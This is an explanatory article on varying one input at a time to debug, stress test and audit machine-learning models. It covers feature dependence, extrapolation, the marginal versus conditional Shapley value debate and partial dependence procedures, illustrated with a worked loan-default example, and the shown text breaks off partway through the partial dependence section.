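# Changing one input at a time to debug, stress test and audit a machine-learning model

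## What it means to change one input and hold the rest fixed

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to past records, that turns a description of a case into a prediction. For example, it might turn a loan applicant's details into a probability of default. Many models contain so many fitted numbers that reading them reveals little about how the prediction depends on any one input. To find out, analysts take a record, change one entry, leave the others as they were and compare the two predictions. This is called a *ceteris paribus* ("other things equal") comparison. Several well-known explanation methods repeat it over many records and average the results.

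The comparison is easy to make but can be hard to interpret, because inputs in real data tend to vary together. For example, older applicants have usually worked for longer. An analyst who changes only one entry may produce a record that no applicant could have, such as a 25-year-old with 35 years of employment, and the model will still return a prediction for it. Whether that prediction is useful depends on the question the analyst is trying to answer.

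### The model as a function

Mathematically, a trained model is a function *f*. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a map from ℝᵖ to ℝ, which takes the values of *p* features and returns one number. A feature is one input variable, such as age or income, and a record holds one value for each feature. To change feature *j* and hold the rest fixed, an analyst splits the record into xⱼ and the remaining values, x₋ⱼ, replaces xⱼ with a new value *z*, and computes f(z, x₋ⱼ). Scholbeck and colleagues do this with a census tract from the well-known Boston housing dataset, raising the average number of rooms per dwelling from 6.54 to 7.54 and keeping the crime rate, the tax rate and every other entry the same.

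Take a lender whose model estimates the probability of default from two features:

f(age, years employed) = 0.40 − 0.005 × age − 0.10 if years employed are 10 or more.

Four applicants come to the lender.

| Age | Years employed | Predicted probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0.275 |
| 35 | 8 | 0.225 |
| 45 | 18 | 0.075 |
| 60 | 35 | 0 |

If we give the 25-year-old the oldest applicant's 35 years of employment, the formula yields 0.40 − 0.125 − 0.10 = 0.175, even though this person would have started work ten years before being born. Training uses a finite set of records, but the resulting function has a value for every combination of inputs, including impossible ones.

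### Dependent features

Whether such a replacement makes sense depends on the feature's marginal and conditional distributions. The marginal distribution gives how often each value of the feature occurs across all records. Among the four applicants, years employed takes the values 2, 8, 18 and 35, each with probability one quarter. The conditional distribution gives how often each value occurs among records that share certain values of the other features. Given an age of 25, years employed is always 2; given an age under 40, it is 2 or 8 with equal probability. Two features are independent if the conditional distribution of one equals its marginal distribution for every value of the other. Otherwise they are dependent, and knowing one gives information about the other.

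The difference matters when an analyst chooses replacement values. Suppose the analyst pairs each of the four ages with a value for years employed drawn from the marginal distribution. Sixteen combinations are equally likely. If nobody starts work before age 16, four of them are impossible: 18 or 35 years of employment at age 25, and 35 years at ages 35 and 45. Draws from the conditional distribution given age never produce these records. Methods that ignore the fixed features when replacing values are called marginal, and those that take them into account are called conditional.

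Independent inputs would not pose this difficulty, but they are uncommon. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) gives the number of standing orders and the size of a mobile phone bill as an example of financial features that may be largely independent. Many others, such as loan amount, are naturally correlated, and according to the article, practitioners often overlook textbook warnings about this.

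The usual check for dependence is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two features follow a straight line. It detects the dependence among the four applicants, where it is 0.99, but it can miss non-linear dependence entirely. Suppose equal numbers of applicants are aged 25, 45 and 65, and work 20, 40 and 20 hours a week respectively. Age determines hours, and no 25-year-old in these data works 40 hours, yet the correlation is exactly zero because the rise in hours before 45 cancels the fall after it. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that independent features always have zero correlation, but zero correlation does not prove independence. They show two strongly dependent features for which a test based on Pearson correlation does not reject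 independence, while a test based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect non-linear dependence, does. They advise using at least one measure of that kind alongside the correlation.

Mutual information is another such measure. It compares the joint probability P(c, d) of each pair of values with the product P(c)P(d) that independence would imply:

MI = Σ P(c, d) · log [ P(c, d) / (P(c) P(d)) ].

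If the features are independent, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0. A normalised version divides twice this sum by the total of the two features' entropies (entropy measures how much a feature varies), which usually gives a result between 0 and 1. For age and weekly hours in the example, the result is about 0.73, although their correlation is zero.

The same gap between correlation and mutual information appears in real data, in a milder form. *Data and Models*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes 333 penguins of three species from the Palmer Archipelago in Antarctica. Body mass has a correlation of 0.87 with flipper length and only −0.47 with bill depth, but the two pairs have similar normalised mutual information. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups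 are pooled. Within each species, heavier penguins have deeper bills. But Gentoo penguins are heavier than the others and have shallower bills, so the correlation becomes negative when the species are pooled. (The chapter prints "deeper" for the Gentoo bills, which contradicts the negative correlation it reports.)

Checking features two at a time can still miss unrealistic combinations. In *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, another chapter of the textbook, Molnar changes the bill depth of the lightest Gentoo in the data. The new depth is realistic for a bird of that mass and for a Gentoo, but not for a Gentoo of that mass. The equally light penguins with such bills belong to other species, and the Gentoos with such bills are heavier.

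Molnar's penguin is implausible, but the same construction can produce a loan applicant who could not exist. Suppose a record gives the applicant's age as 40, with 18 years at the current employer and 18 years with earlier employers. Together, these values mean that the applicant started work by the age of four. A scatter plot of any two of the features would not reveal the problem, because each pair of values is plausible. A 40-year-old may have spent 18 years with one employer, or 18 years with earlier ones, and many 60-year-olds have done both.

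### Two forms of extrapolation

A prediction made where the model had little or no training data is an extrapolation. In *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) predict water quality in American lakes. They distinguish between new cases that have a value outside the earlier range of an individual variable and those that combine values in a new way.

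The lender's model can go wrong in both ways. If the four applicants stand for its training data, an age of 70 is out of range, and for a 70-year-old with at least ten years of employment the formula gives −0.05, which is not a valid probability. For the 25-year-old with 35 years of employment, both numbers occur in the table but never in the same row. The prediction of 0.175 looks plausible, so this kind of error is easier to miss. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, found that most methods for identifying extrapolation in models of where species live checked the range of each variable separately. Their tool detects both forms, which ecologists now call type 1 novelty (out of range) and type 2 novelty (within every range, but in a new combination), as in *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub*.

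The same learning algorithm can behave quite differently inside and outside the range of its training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on values of *x* between −5 and 5, with a target equal to x² plus noise. They then increased *x* by 1 for each record, which moved every record above 4 out of the training range, and the resulting changes in prediction became irregular and unsuitable for interpretation. This happened because a tree splits the data at thresholds and returns one constant for everything beyond its last threshold. The forest's prediction therefore stays the same between 5 and 6, although the true curve rises by 11.

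Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, tested a random forest on a combination of inputs missing from its training data. They simulated 1,000 records with two features, x₁ and x₂, which ranged from −1 to 1 and were never both positive. The target was 10x₁², plus 1 if x₂ was at least 0, plus a little noise. Where both features were positive, the forest's predictions rose roughly in proportion to x₁², a pattern it had learned from the rest of the space. In this simulation the pattern happens to match the formula that generated the data, but an analyst with real data has no formula to compare it with, and Goldstein and colleagues expect other algorithms to extrapolate differently.

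The training data can't be used to determine which extrapolation is right. Suppose the lender had a second model, identical to *f* except that the deduction of 0.10 for long employment applied only from the age of 40. The two models agree on all four applicants, but for the impossible 25-year-old *f* returns 0.175 and the second model returns 0.275. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) describes how models fitted to the same data, with similarly good results on test data, generally disagree when they have to extrapolate.

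An assumption about the form of the relationship can settle the question. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) study combinatorial extrapolation, such as predicting the response to a combination of drugs from the responses to each drug given alone. An additive model makes this prediction by summing the separate effects, but it cannot represent interactions between the drugs. Šola and colleagues prove that a model with interactions can also be recovered from such data if it belongs to a particular class. One requirement is that the interaction part must strictly increase or strictly decrease with a random noise term inside it. Their neural-network implementation does not explicitly enforce all the assumptions of the proof, so its success on test data is mainly evidence about those data sets and does not guarantee success on new ones. The lender's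 formula is additive, so its figure of 0.175 depends on the assumption that long employment lowers risk equally at every age, which the data on the four applicants cannot confirm.

The boundary of the training data is less clear. One rule, which Bartley and colleagues trace to the statistician Cook, uses a record's leverage, x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀, where x₀ is the new record and X is the table of training records. A prediction counts as an extrapolation if the new record's leverage exceeds the largest leverage in the training data. In a table of the four applicants with a constant term, no applicant's leverage can exceed 1. The impossible record has a leverage of about 124, because the applicants lie close to a straight line and the record lies far off it. The idea behind Cook's rule is a hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, but a hull can enclose empty space. In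 the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, half of the empty quadrant lies inside the hull of the data. Even a single feature can have a gap within its range. If most incomes are below 100,000 and one is 2 million, an income of 1 million is in range but has no neighbours. The amount of data near a record therefore matters more for interpreting its prediction than the position of an outer boundary.

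Models also extrapolate on real records, so changing one input by hand adds to a problem that already exists in ordinary use. *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (2022) found that about half of the test records in the adult income data, a standard benchmark for social applications of machine learning, required some extrapolation. In a set of patient records, the share was about 15%. The paper rejects the view that extrapolation is trivial, which some have inferred from other researchers' argument that learning with more than 100 features always amounts to extrapolation. It notes that many applications use only 10 to 50 features, and that many of the patient records required more extrapolation than was medically proper.

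### Debugging, stress testing and auditing

People who change inputs by hand are usually debugging, stress testing or auditing a model. In debugging, they check which inputs the model uses and whether it uses them as its builders intended, so that the builders can repair faults. In stress testing, they check how the model behaves on inputs that are extreme, rare or absent from its training data. In auditing, they check whether the model meets an outside standard, such as the rule that a lending decision should not depend on an applicant's sex.

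An impossible record is more useful for some of these than for others. Freiesleben and König accept that probing a model beyond its data gives further insight for purposes such as debugging and checking robustness, but they hold that most explanations should concern the region where the model is at least supposedly competent. Molnar and colleagues likewise call extrapolation problematic for studying a model's behaviour on realistic data, but allow that it can be the right choice for studying its sensitivity outside that data. On either account, the 0.175 accurately describes the lender's formula but does not estimate anyone's risk.

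## Deciding whether the question is about the model or the data

Suppose a lender's model uses years of employment but not age, and a colleague asks whether age matters. The engineer who maintains the model can answer no, because changing the age entry never changes the prediction. An analyst who studies defaults can answer yes, because older applicants have usually worked longer, so we can infer something about the prediction from an applicant's age. Both are right. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, would call the engineer's answer *true to the model* because it describes how this trained function responds to its inputs, whether or not those inputs occur. They would call the analyst's answer *true to the data* because it describes what we can infer from the features about the outcome or the prediction, given how the features occur together.

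An explanation meant to be true to the model can use unrealistic inputs, because the model gives an output for them too, but one meant to be true to the data should exclude records that never occur. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction for Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the features. Marginal and conditional replacement can give completely different Shapley values.

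### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. Let v(S) be what a group S of players would earn without the others. When player *i* joins the group, earnings change by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This contribution depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over all the orders in which the *n* players can join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

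where the sum runs over every group S that lacks player *i*, and the weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. In machine learning the features are the players, the prediction for one record takes the place of the earnings, and joining the team means becoming known. The values for a record add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

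A model cannot compute anything from a record with missing entries, so v(S) needs a rule for the features that are still unknown. The conditional method uses

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the average prediction over records that share the known values x_S. The marginal method uses

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which keeps the known values and fills in the rest with draws from the whole population, independently of x_S. Chen and colleagues use the words "observational" for the conditional method and "interventional" for the marginal one. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, write "on-manifold" and "off-manifold", the manifold being the region in which real records lie.

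The lender's formula from the previous section shows how the two differ. It gives the 25-year-old with 2 years of employment a default probability of 0.275. The average for the four applicants is 0.144, so there is a difference of 0.131 to divide between age and years employed. If only the age is known, the marginal method combines it with each applicant's years of employment in turn. Two of these four combinations are impossible. The predictions are 0.275 twice and 0.175 twice, which average 0.225. If only the 2 years of employment are known, the average over the four ages is 0.194. Age therefore adds 0.081 and years employed adds 0.050, whichever becomes known first.

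Only one of the four applicants is 25, and only one has worked for 2 years. In the conditional method, either fact alone identifies the applicant and moves the average to 0.275. Whichever feature comes first gets credit for the whole change, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of it, or 0.066.

If the features were independent, the two methods would agree, because the conditional distribution would be the marginal one.

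### Credit for an unused feature

The disagreement is sharpest when the model doesn't use a feature at all. One example is the model f = x₁, where the features x₁ and x₂ are each standard normal and have a correlation of 0.9. The record to be explained is (1, 1), for which the model predicts 1. The average prediction is 0, and the expected value of x₁ given x₂ = 1 is 0.9.

| Known features | v(S), marginal method | v(S), conditional method |
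|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal method, x₁ contributes 1 in either order and x₂ contributes nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). With the conditional method, x₁ contributes 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, an average of 0.55. x₂ contributes 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it averages 0.45, almost half the credit, even though the model never uses it.

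That 0.45 has a meaning. Someone who learns x₂ before x₁ can already predict most of the output, and the conditional method pays for information from whatever feature supplies it. The payment can exceed half. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) derives the conditional values for any linear model with two standardised features, f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with correlation ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)
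φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁).

When f = x₁, the unused feature x₂ receives an attribution of ρx₂/2. For the record (1, 2) with ρ = 0.9, x₂ receives 0.9 and x₁ receives 0.1, even though x₁ alone determines the prediction.

These results violate the Dummy property, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) state in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A feature is a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever the values of the other features, and the property requires that such a feature receive zero credit. The marginal method satisfies it. Game theory has an older axiom of the same name, which concerns players who add nothing to v. The conditional method does satisfy that axiom, and the shared name has caused some confusion. In the table, x₂ is a dummy in the model, but it adds 0.9 to the conditional v, so it is not a dummy in the game.

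Even advocates of the conditional method see the appeal of requiring that a feature with no influence on the prediction get no credit. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) write that giving such a feature credit "would be very odd", but their own definition of v does so whenever the feature is correlated with one that the model uses.

### Three studies

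Chen and colleagues compare the methods on three real data sets, using only linear models. In one study, they used data on 25,535 people from NHANES, an American health survey, from 1999 to 2014 to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). On test data it had an AUC of 0.772, which is the chance that it ranks a random person who died above a random survivor.

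The conditional method gave credit to BMI, which the model does not use, and the marginal method gave it none. Including BMI also made the other features relatively less important than in a conditional explanation that listed only the four the model uses. An analyst can therefore change the conditional explanation of a fixed model by adding a column to the list of features to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, but they note that a correlation analysis could do so as well. The study illustrates the two definitions but cannot show which is better, because the marginal value of an unused feature is necessarily zero.

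Chen and colleagues compared the marginal and conditional methods of computing Shapley values on loan data. They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, would default. They imagined applicants who want to lower their predicted risk and use the explanation to decide what to change. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set the top feature to its mean, then the next, up to ten features, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each step. Changing features in the order given by the marginal method lowered the log odds far more than using the conditional method's order. They conclude that the marginal method suits applicants who want to know how a particular bank's model treats them.

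The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment adds little support for it. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and the marginal Shapley value of feature *i* in a linear model is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the feature's mean. Setting xᵢ to μᵢ changes the output by βᵢ(μᵢ − xᵢ), which is exactly −φᵢ. An applicant who starts with the largest marginal value and works down therefore gets the largest fall that any ranking could produce after any number of steps. The measure favours the marginal method by construction, and no data set could have made it lose. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the result makes sense for this reason. The record (1, 2) shows what goes wrong with the other ranking: an applicant who followed the conditional values for f = x₁ would change x₂ first and gain nothing.

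The exercise also falls short of useful advice, because an applicant cannot set age to its mean. Sundararajan and Najmi address this with Baseline Shapley, their version of the marginal method, which fills in unknown features from one chosen comparison record instead of the whole population. If the comparison record has the same age as the applicant, age receives no credit, and the explanation covers only features the applicant could change.

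The remaining study uses a model as a tool to learn about nature. Cancer researchers want to know which genes determine how a patient responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but simulated the drug response so that they would know which genes caused it. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random as the causes and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, using conditional values for one ranking and marginal values for the other. Both rankings did better than chance, and at each position in the list the conditional ranking had recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking.

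The difference arises because the Lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others, which may include a cause. The marginal method then gives the dropped gene zero credit, as the Dummy property requires, while the conditional method gives it a share of the credit of the genes correlated with it. This test is fairer than the study of loans because the 40 genes do not depend on either definition of v, but it is only one simulation. The conditional method also credits genes that are merely correlated with a cause, and how much harm this does will vary with the correlations in the data.

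Chen and colleagues then obtained a similar improvement without the conditional method. They replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients. With two nearly identical genes, a Lasso may produce f = x₁. An elastic net would produce something like f = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, because splitting the weight reduces the sum of the squared coefficients from 1 to 0.5. For the record (1, 1), the marginal values of the elastic net model are (0.5, 0.5), close to the (0.55, 0.45) that the conditional method gave for f = x₁. In the gene data, marginal values recovered more of the causes from the elastic net than from the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values for the Lasso.

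Switching to an elastic net served the same purpose as the conditional method. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities that the conditional method needs took six hours on a 2018 laptop. A biologist can switch models because they don't need to keep the original one, but a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan can't, because the elastic net isn't the model that made the decision.

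### The dispute over which method to use

Most researchers have argued for one method in general. The dispute goes back to SHAP, the software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used to popularize Shapley values in machine learning. Their 2017 paper defined v by the conditional formula. Because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, the software approximated them with marginal averages, assuming that the features are independent. Aas and colleagues tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) objected in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the definition itself should have used marginal averages.

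Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of a person, such as an applicant's age, from the number entered into the model. The two normally agree, but an analyst can enter any number, and the entries cause the output. Setting one entry doesn't change the others, which keep their usual joint distribution. Averaging the output over that distribution gives the marginal formula. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], the expected output Y after an intervention that fixes the entries in S. Conditioning on X_S = x_S instead changes the distribution of the other entries, so a feature gets credit for the effects of features correlated with it.

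Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar view by considering which properties an explanation should have. They fitted a Lasso to data on 442 diabetes patients with ten features, and the model used only three: BMI, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The conditional method also gave credit to the seven unused features. They found the method fragile as well, because adding a tiny amount of noise to the data can make every value unique. When every value in a record is unique, as in the lender's table, each known value identifies the record, and all features receive equal credit whatever the model does. An analyst can treat nearby values as matches, but the results then depend on how close the values must be to count as a match.

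One of their complaints is that, under the conditional method, the credit for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the credits. This complaint is weaker than it looks, because the difference arises only when the list of features changes. In their example, one model uses only *y* and the other only *x*, and they explain each with its own feature alone before explaining the sum with both. With both features on the list throughout, the credits would add up, since a conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages. The example shows the same sensitivity to the list of features that appeared when Chen and colleagues added BMI.

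Rozenfeld, who works at the bank Capital One, makes the broadest criticism, that the conditional method treats correlation as causation. If x₁ causes x₂, a causal version of the Shapley value considers only the order in which x₁ comes first, and the credit in the worked case is (1, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, it considers only the reverse order, and the credit is (0.1, 0.9). The average of the two is (0.55, 0.45), which is the conditional answer. Rozenfeld therefore interprets the conditional method as assuming that each feature causes the other and averaging the two results.

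The algebra is correct, but it does not prove the charge. Every Shapley value for two features is an average over the two orders in which we could learn them, and those orders need not be causal. We can predict the weather from a barometer and the barometer's reading from the weather, though only the weather affects the other. Rozenfeld's argument rules out interpreting conditional values as causal effects, but we can still interpret them as information.

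The case for the conditional method starts from that reading. Aas and colleagues want v(S) to represent what we can say about a prediction when we know only the features in S, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. If we knew only that an applicant was 25, we wouldn't base our guess on the possibility of 35 years of employment. In Aas and colleagues' study of mortgage defaults, which used 28 features drawn from customers' account histories, the choice of method could reverse an explanation. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method was the one that lowered it most under the original SHAP method.

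Frye and colleagues add that marginal values can differ between models whose outputs never differ in practice. An example is the lender's formula and its variant, which restricts the deduction for long employment to people aged 40 or over. The two models' Shapley values for the 25-year-old with 2 years of employment are as follows.

| Deduction for long employment | Marginal: age | Marginal: years employed | Conditional: age | Conditional: years employed |
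|---|---|---|---|---|
| at any age | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| only from age 40 | 0.106 | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

The marginal values differ only because the models return different predictions for a 25-year-old with 18 or 35 years of employment. Frye and colleagues consider this a dangerous defect, since a developer can exploit it to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. Janzing and colleagues would consider the difference correct, because the two models are different functions.

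Another objection is that the marginal method describes even the function poorly. Frye and colleagues argue that it is not a controlled study of how the output depends on each input, because it feeds the model kinds of records it was not trained on, and a complex model may behave erratically on them. The same objection applies to permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among records.

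They support the objection with a simulation of 10,000 records, 1% of which are outliers. Each record has 20 features. In a normal record, all 20 are noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five follow the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, identified the outliers perfectly. A good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to those five features. The marginal method failed to do so in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest, while the conditional method had a far lower error rate. The marginal method mixes values from different records, which breaks the link between the features. This creates artificial outliers, and the method then compares the real outlier with them.

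Frye and colleagues also explain why conditional values can provide information about the world beyond the model. If a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the conditional v(S) becomes p(y | x_S), the probability of the outcome given the known features, which does not depend on the model. To test this, they predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate random forest for every subset of the ten answers, 1,024 in all, and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the conditional values of one forest trained on all ten answers, and disagreed with the marginal values. This agreement depends on having a good model. If the model is poor, conditional values still describe how informative the features are about its predictions, but those predictions are no longer a good guide to the outcome.

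Some of the other experimental evidence is circular, because each side tested its method against a right answer defined by that method. Aas and colleagues measured errors as the distance from Shapley values defined by the conditional formula. In a simulation with ten features, their best method had an average error of 0.199, against 1.182 for the original SHAP method. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the marginal value, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), as the truth. The marginal method was more accurate on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. The outlier and gene simulations are more informative because their right answers come from how the researchers generated the data. But both concern a pattern in the data, which is the kind of question that the conditional method is for.

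Because both answers are defensible, some doubt the whole approach. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values generally don't suit the purpose people use them for, and advises against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that each method has a clear interpretation once the analyst has stated the purpose. They think explanations should be true to the model for most uses, but true to the data for scientific discovery. Molnar and colleagues take broadly the same position, and their advice on extrapolation also depends on whether the analyst cares about realistic data.

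This is the most convincing of the three positions, because the arguments on either side mostly show that one method is badly suited to the other side's question. But "How does the model behave?" can refer to every possible input or only to the people who will actually apply, and the marginal method mixes the two. The lender's engineer, who wants to know what the code does, can accept an average that includes impossible applicants, but a manager who wants to know how the model treats young applicants should not, even though that question is also about the model. The conditional method has a drawback too, because it needs an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and that estimate is a second model that may also be wrong.

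### When an unrealistic input is informative

When features always move together in the data, realistic inputs cannot show which of them the model uses. Only a record that separates them can. For example, adding more applicants like the first four would never distinguish the lender's formula from its variant, but adding the impossible 25-year-old with 35 years of employment does. The objection about wild behaviour still applies, so with a complex model it is sensible to try several such records before drawing a conclusion.

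Unrealistic inputs also matter when the deployed model may receive inputs unlike those in its training data. If a clerk swaps the digits of a 52-year-old's age, the record describes a 25-year-old with 35 years of employment. The model will still score this impossible record, giving a default probability of 0.175 instead of 0.04, with nothing to signal the error. Other inputs are realistic but missing from the training data because the lender has not yet had such applicants. One example is a 60-year-old with 2 years of employment who has just returned to work after a long absence. The model gives this person a probability of 0.10, lower than that of either applicant under 40, although its training data included no older people with short work histories. The lender needs to know about that prediction before such people apply, but a method limited to past combinations would leave it out.

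The third use is to check a rule that should hold for every input. If a rule allows no exceptions, one counterexample refutes it, however unlikely the record. For instance, a probability must not be negative, but the lender's formula gives a negative one for a 70-year-old. A bank might also require that the prediction stay the same when only the applicant's sex changes. The Dummy property is also a claim of this kind. A feature is a dummy only if changing it has no effect for *every* combination of the other features, so testing only realistic combinations can't confirm that it is one.

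Conditional values are poorly suited to such checks. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a reviewer who required a model to ignore a feature might see that feature receive conditional credit and wrongly conclude that the model used it. Even a model that passes the check by ignoring an applicant's sex can still respond to other features that reveal it. If the rule is worded to cover only people who could apply, an impossible applicant is not a counterexample.

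### What would happen in the world

People who ask for an explanation of a prediction often want to know what would happen if they changed the feature in real life. The 35-year-old applicant with 8 years of employment might ask what another five years of work would do. Changing only the years of employment, from 8 to 13, lowers the predicted probability of default from 0.225 to 0.125. But the applicant would also be 40 by then, which lowers it to 0.10. The applicant's real chance of defaulting may not match either prediction. Long employment may be a sign of steady habits, in which case staying in a job to improve the score would not make the applicant steadier.

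Janzing and colleagues use "interventional" to mean changing a number in a computer, where Y is the program's output. They say explicitly that they make no claim about causes among features in the real world, where the outcome may even cause the features. For example, Chen and colleagues report that higher systolic blood pressure lowered the mortality model's predictions. This correctly describes the fitted model but should not be taken as medical advice.

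The conditional method does not measure the effect of changing an input in the real world. Frye and colleagues construct a small data set with death as the outcome and two yes-or-no features, which they suggest reading as disease severity and treatment intensity. Deaths are more common with intensive treatment because the sickest patients receive it, but among equally sick patients, those treated intensively die slightly less often. If only the treatment is known, the conditional average of predicted mortality is higher for patients with intensive treatment. This average helps in predicting how a patient will fare but would mislead someone choosing the treatment.

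The marginal average, which keeps the mix of severities the same, shows the small benefit. It equals the real effect of treatment only if the model has learned the true probabilities, severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and death, and treatment does not change the recorded severity. If doctors recorded severity after treatment began, holding it fixed would hide part of the treatment's effect. The model's predictions would be the same whether severity was recorded before or after treatment began, so we can't use them to find out which happened.

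To answer such questions, an analyst has to add causal assumptions, usually as a diagram of which features influence which. Rozenfeld describes versions of the Shapley value that use a partly specified diagram to weight the orders in which features become known. These versions can credit a feature for its indirect effects through other features, but they give up the rule that features with equal contributions receive equal credit. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measures of feature importance need causal context. For the applicant considering working another five years, that context would have to come from knowledge of jobs and debts, because neither the lender's records nor its model contains it.

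## How to vary an input, step by step

Most analyses that vary an input use one of four procedures: ceteris paribus curves, partial dependence, permutation importance or Shapley values. In their basic forms, all four are marginal methods, so they can create unrealistic inputs, and their results describe the model rather than the data. An analyst can use them without seeing inside the model, by running it on chosen records. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on the number of model calls, where one call is one prediction for one record.

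### Ceteris paribus curves

A ceteris paribus curve shows the prediction for one record, *i*, as feature *j* takes different values:

CPᵢ(z) = f(z, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾).

1. Choose a record and a feature.
2. Choose K replacement values, z₁ to z_K. For a categorical feature, these are the categories.
3. For each value, copy the record, enter the value for the chosen feature and run the model on the copy.
4. Plot the K predictions against the values, and mark the record's actual value.

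This takes K calls. For the lender's 25-year-old, the curve for years employed is flat at 0.275 up to 10 years, where it drops to 0.175 and stays there. If nobody starts work before age 16, this applicant can have at most 9 years of employment, so the drop is entirely in the impossible part of the curve. The mark at 2 years, the applicant's actual value, shows how far away the drop is.

The main choice is which replacement values to use. The algorithm in *Ceteris Paribus Plots* spaces them evenly between the feature's smallest and largest values. Molnar and colleagues warn that an even grid works badly for skewed features. For the incomes mentioned earlier, mostly below 100,000 with one of 2 million, a grid from 0 to 2 million in steps of 100,000 puts 18 of its 21 values in the gap between 100,000 and 2 million. They recommend quantiles or values sampled from the data, which follow the feature's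 distribution. Neither choice prevents unrealistic combinations, because 35 years of employment can appear in the data and still be impossible at age 25.

An even grid has an advantage when the analyst is looking for a threshold in the model. The four applicants have worked for 2, 8, 18 and 35 years. A line through the predictions at those values would slope down gradually between 8 and 18, although the prediction actually drops abruptly at 10. Testing every whole year from 2 to 35 would locate the drop with 34 calls to the model.

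Analysts often leave this choice to software defaults without noticing. The *partial_dependence* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, defaults to 100 grid values between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature. An older version of the code, archived in Debian's *_partial_dependence.py*, spaces them evenly. The default plot therefore leaves out the extremes, which a stress tester may most want to see, but the analyst can supply other values with `custom_values`.

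### Partial dependence

Partial dependence averages the ceteris paribus curves of many records. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) gives the definition, which comes from a 2001 paper by the statistician Jerome Friedman:

PDⱼ(z) = E[f(z, X₋ⱼ)],

where the expectation runs over the marginal distribution of the other features. With *n* records, the estimate is (1/n) Σ f(z, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾).

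1. Choose the *n* starting records and K replacement values.
2. Enter the first value for feature *j* in every record, run the model on all of them and average the predictions.
3. Do the same for each of the other values.
4. Plot the K averages against the values.

This takes n × K calls. For the lender's model, two values are enough, one below 10 years and one of 10 years or more.

| Age | Prediction with less than 10 years employed | Prediction with 10 years or more |
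|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| 35 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 45 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19375 | 0.09375 |

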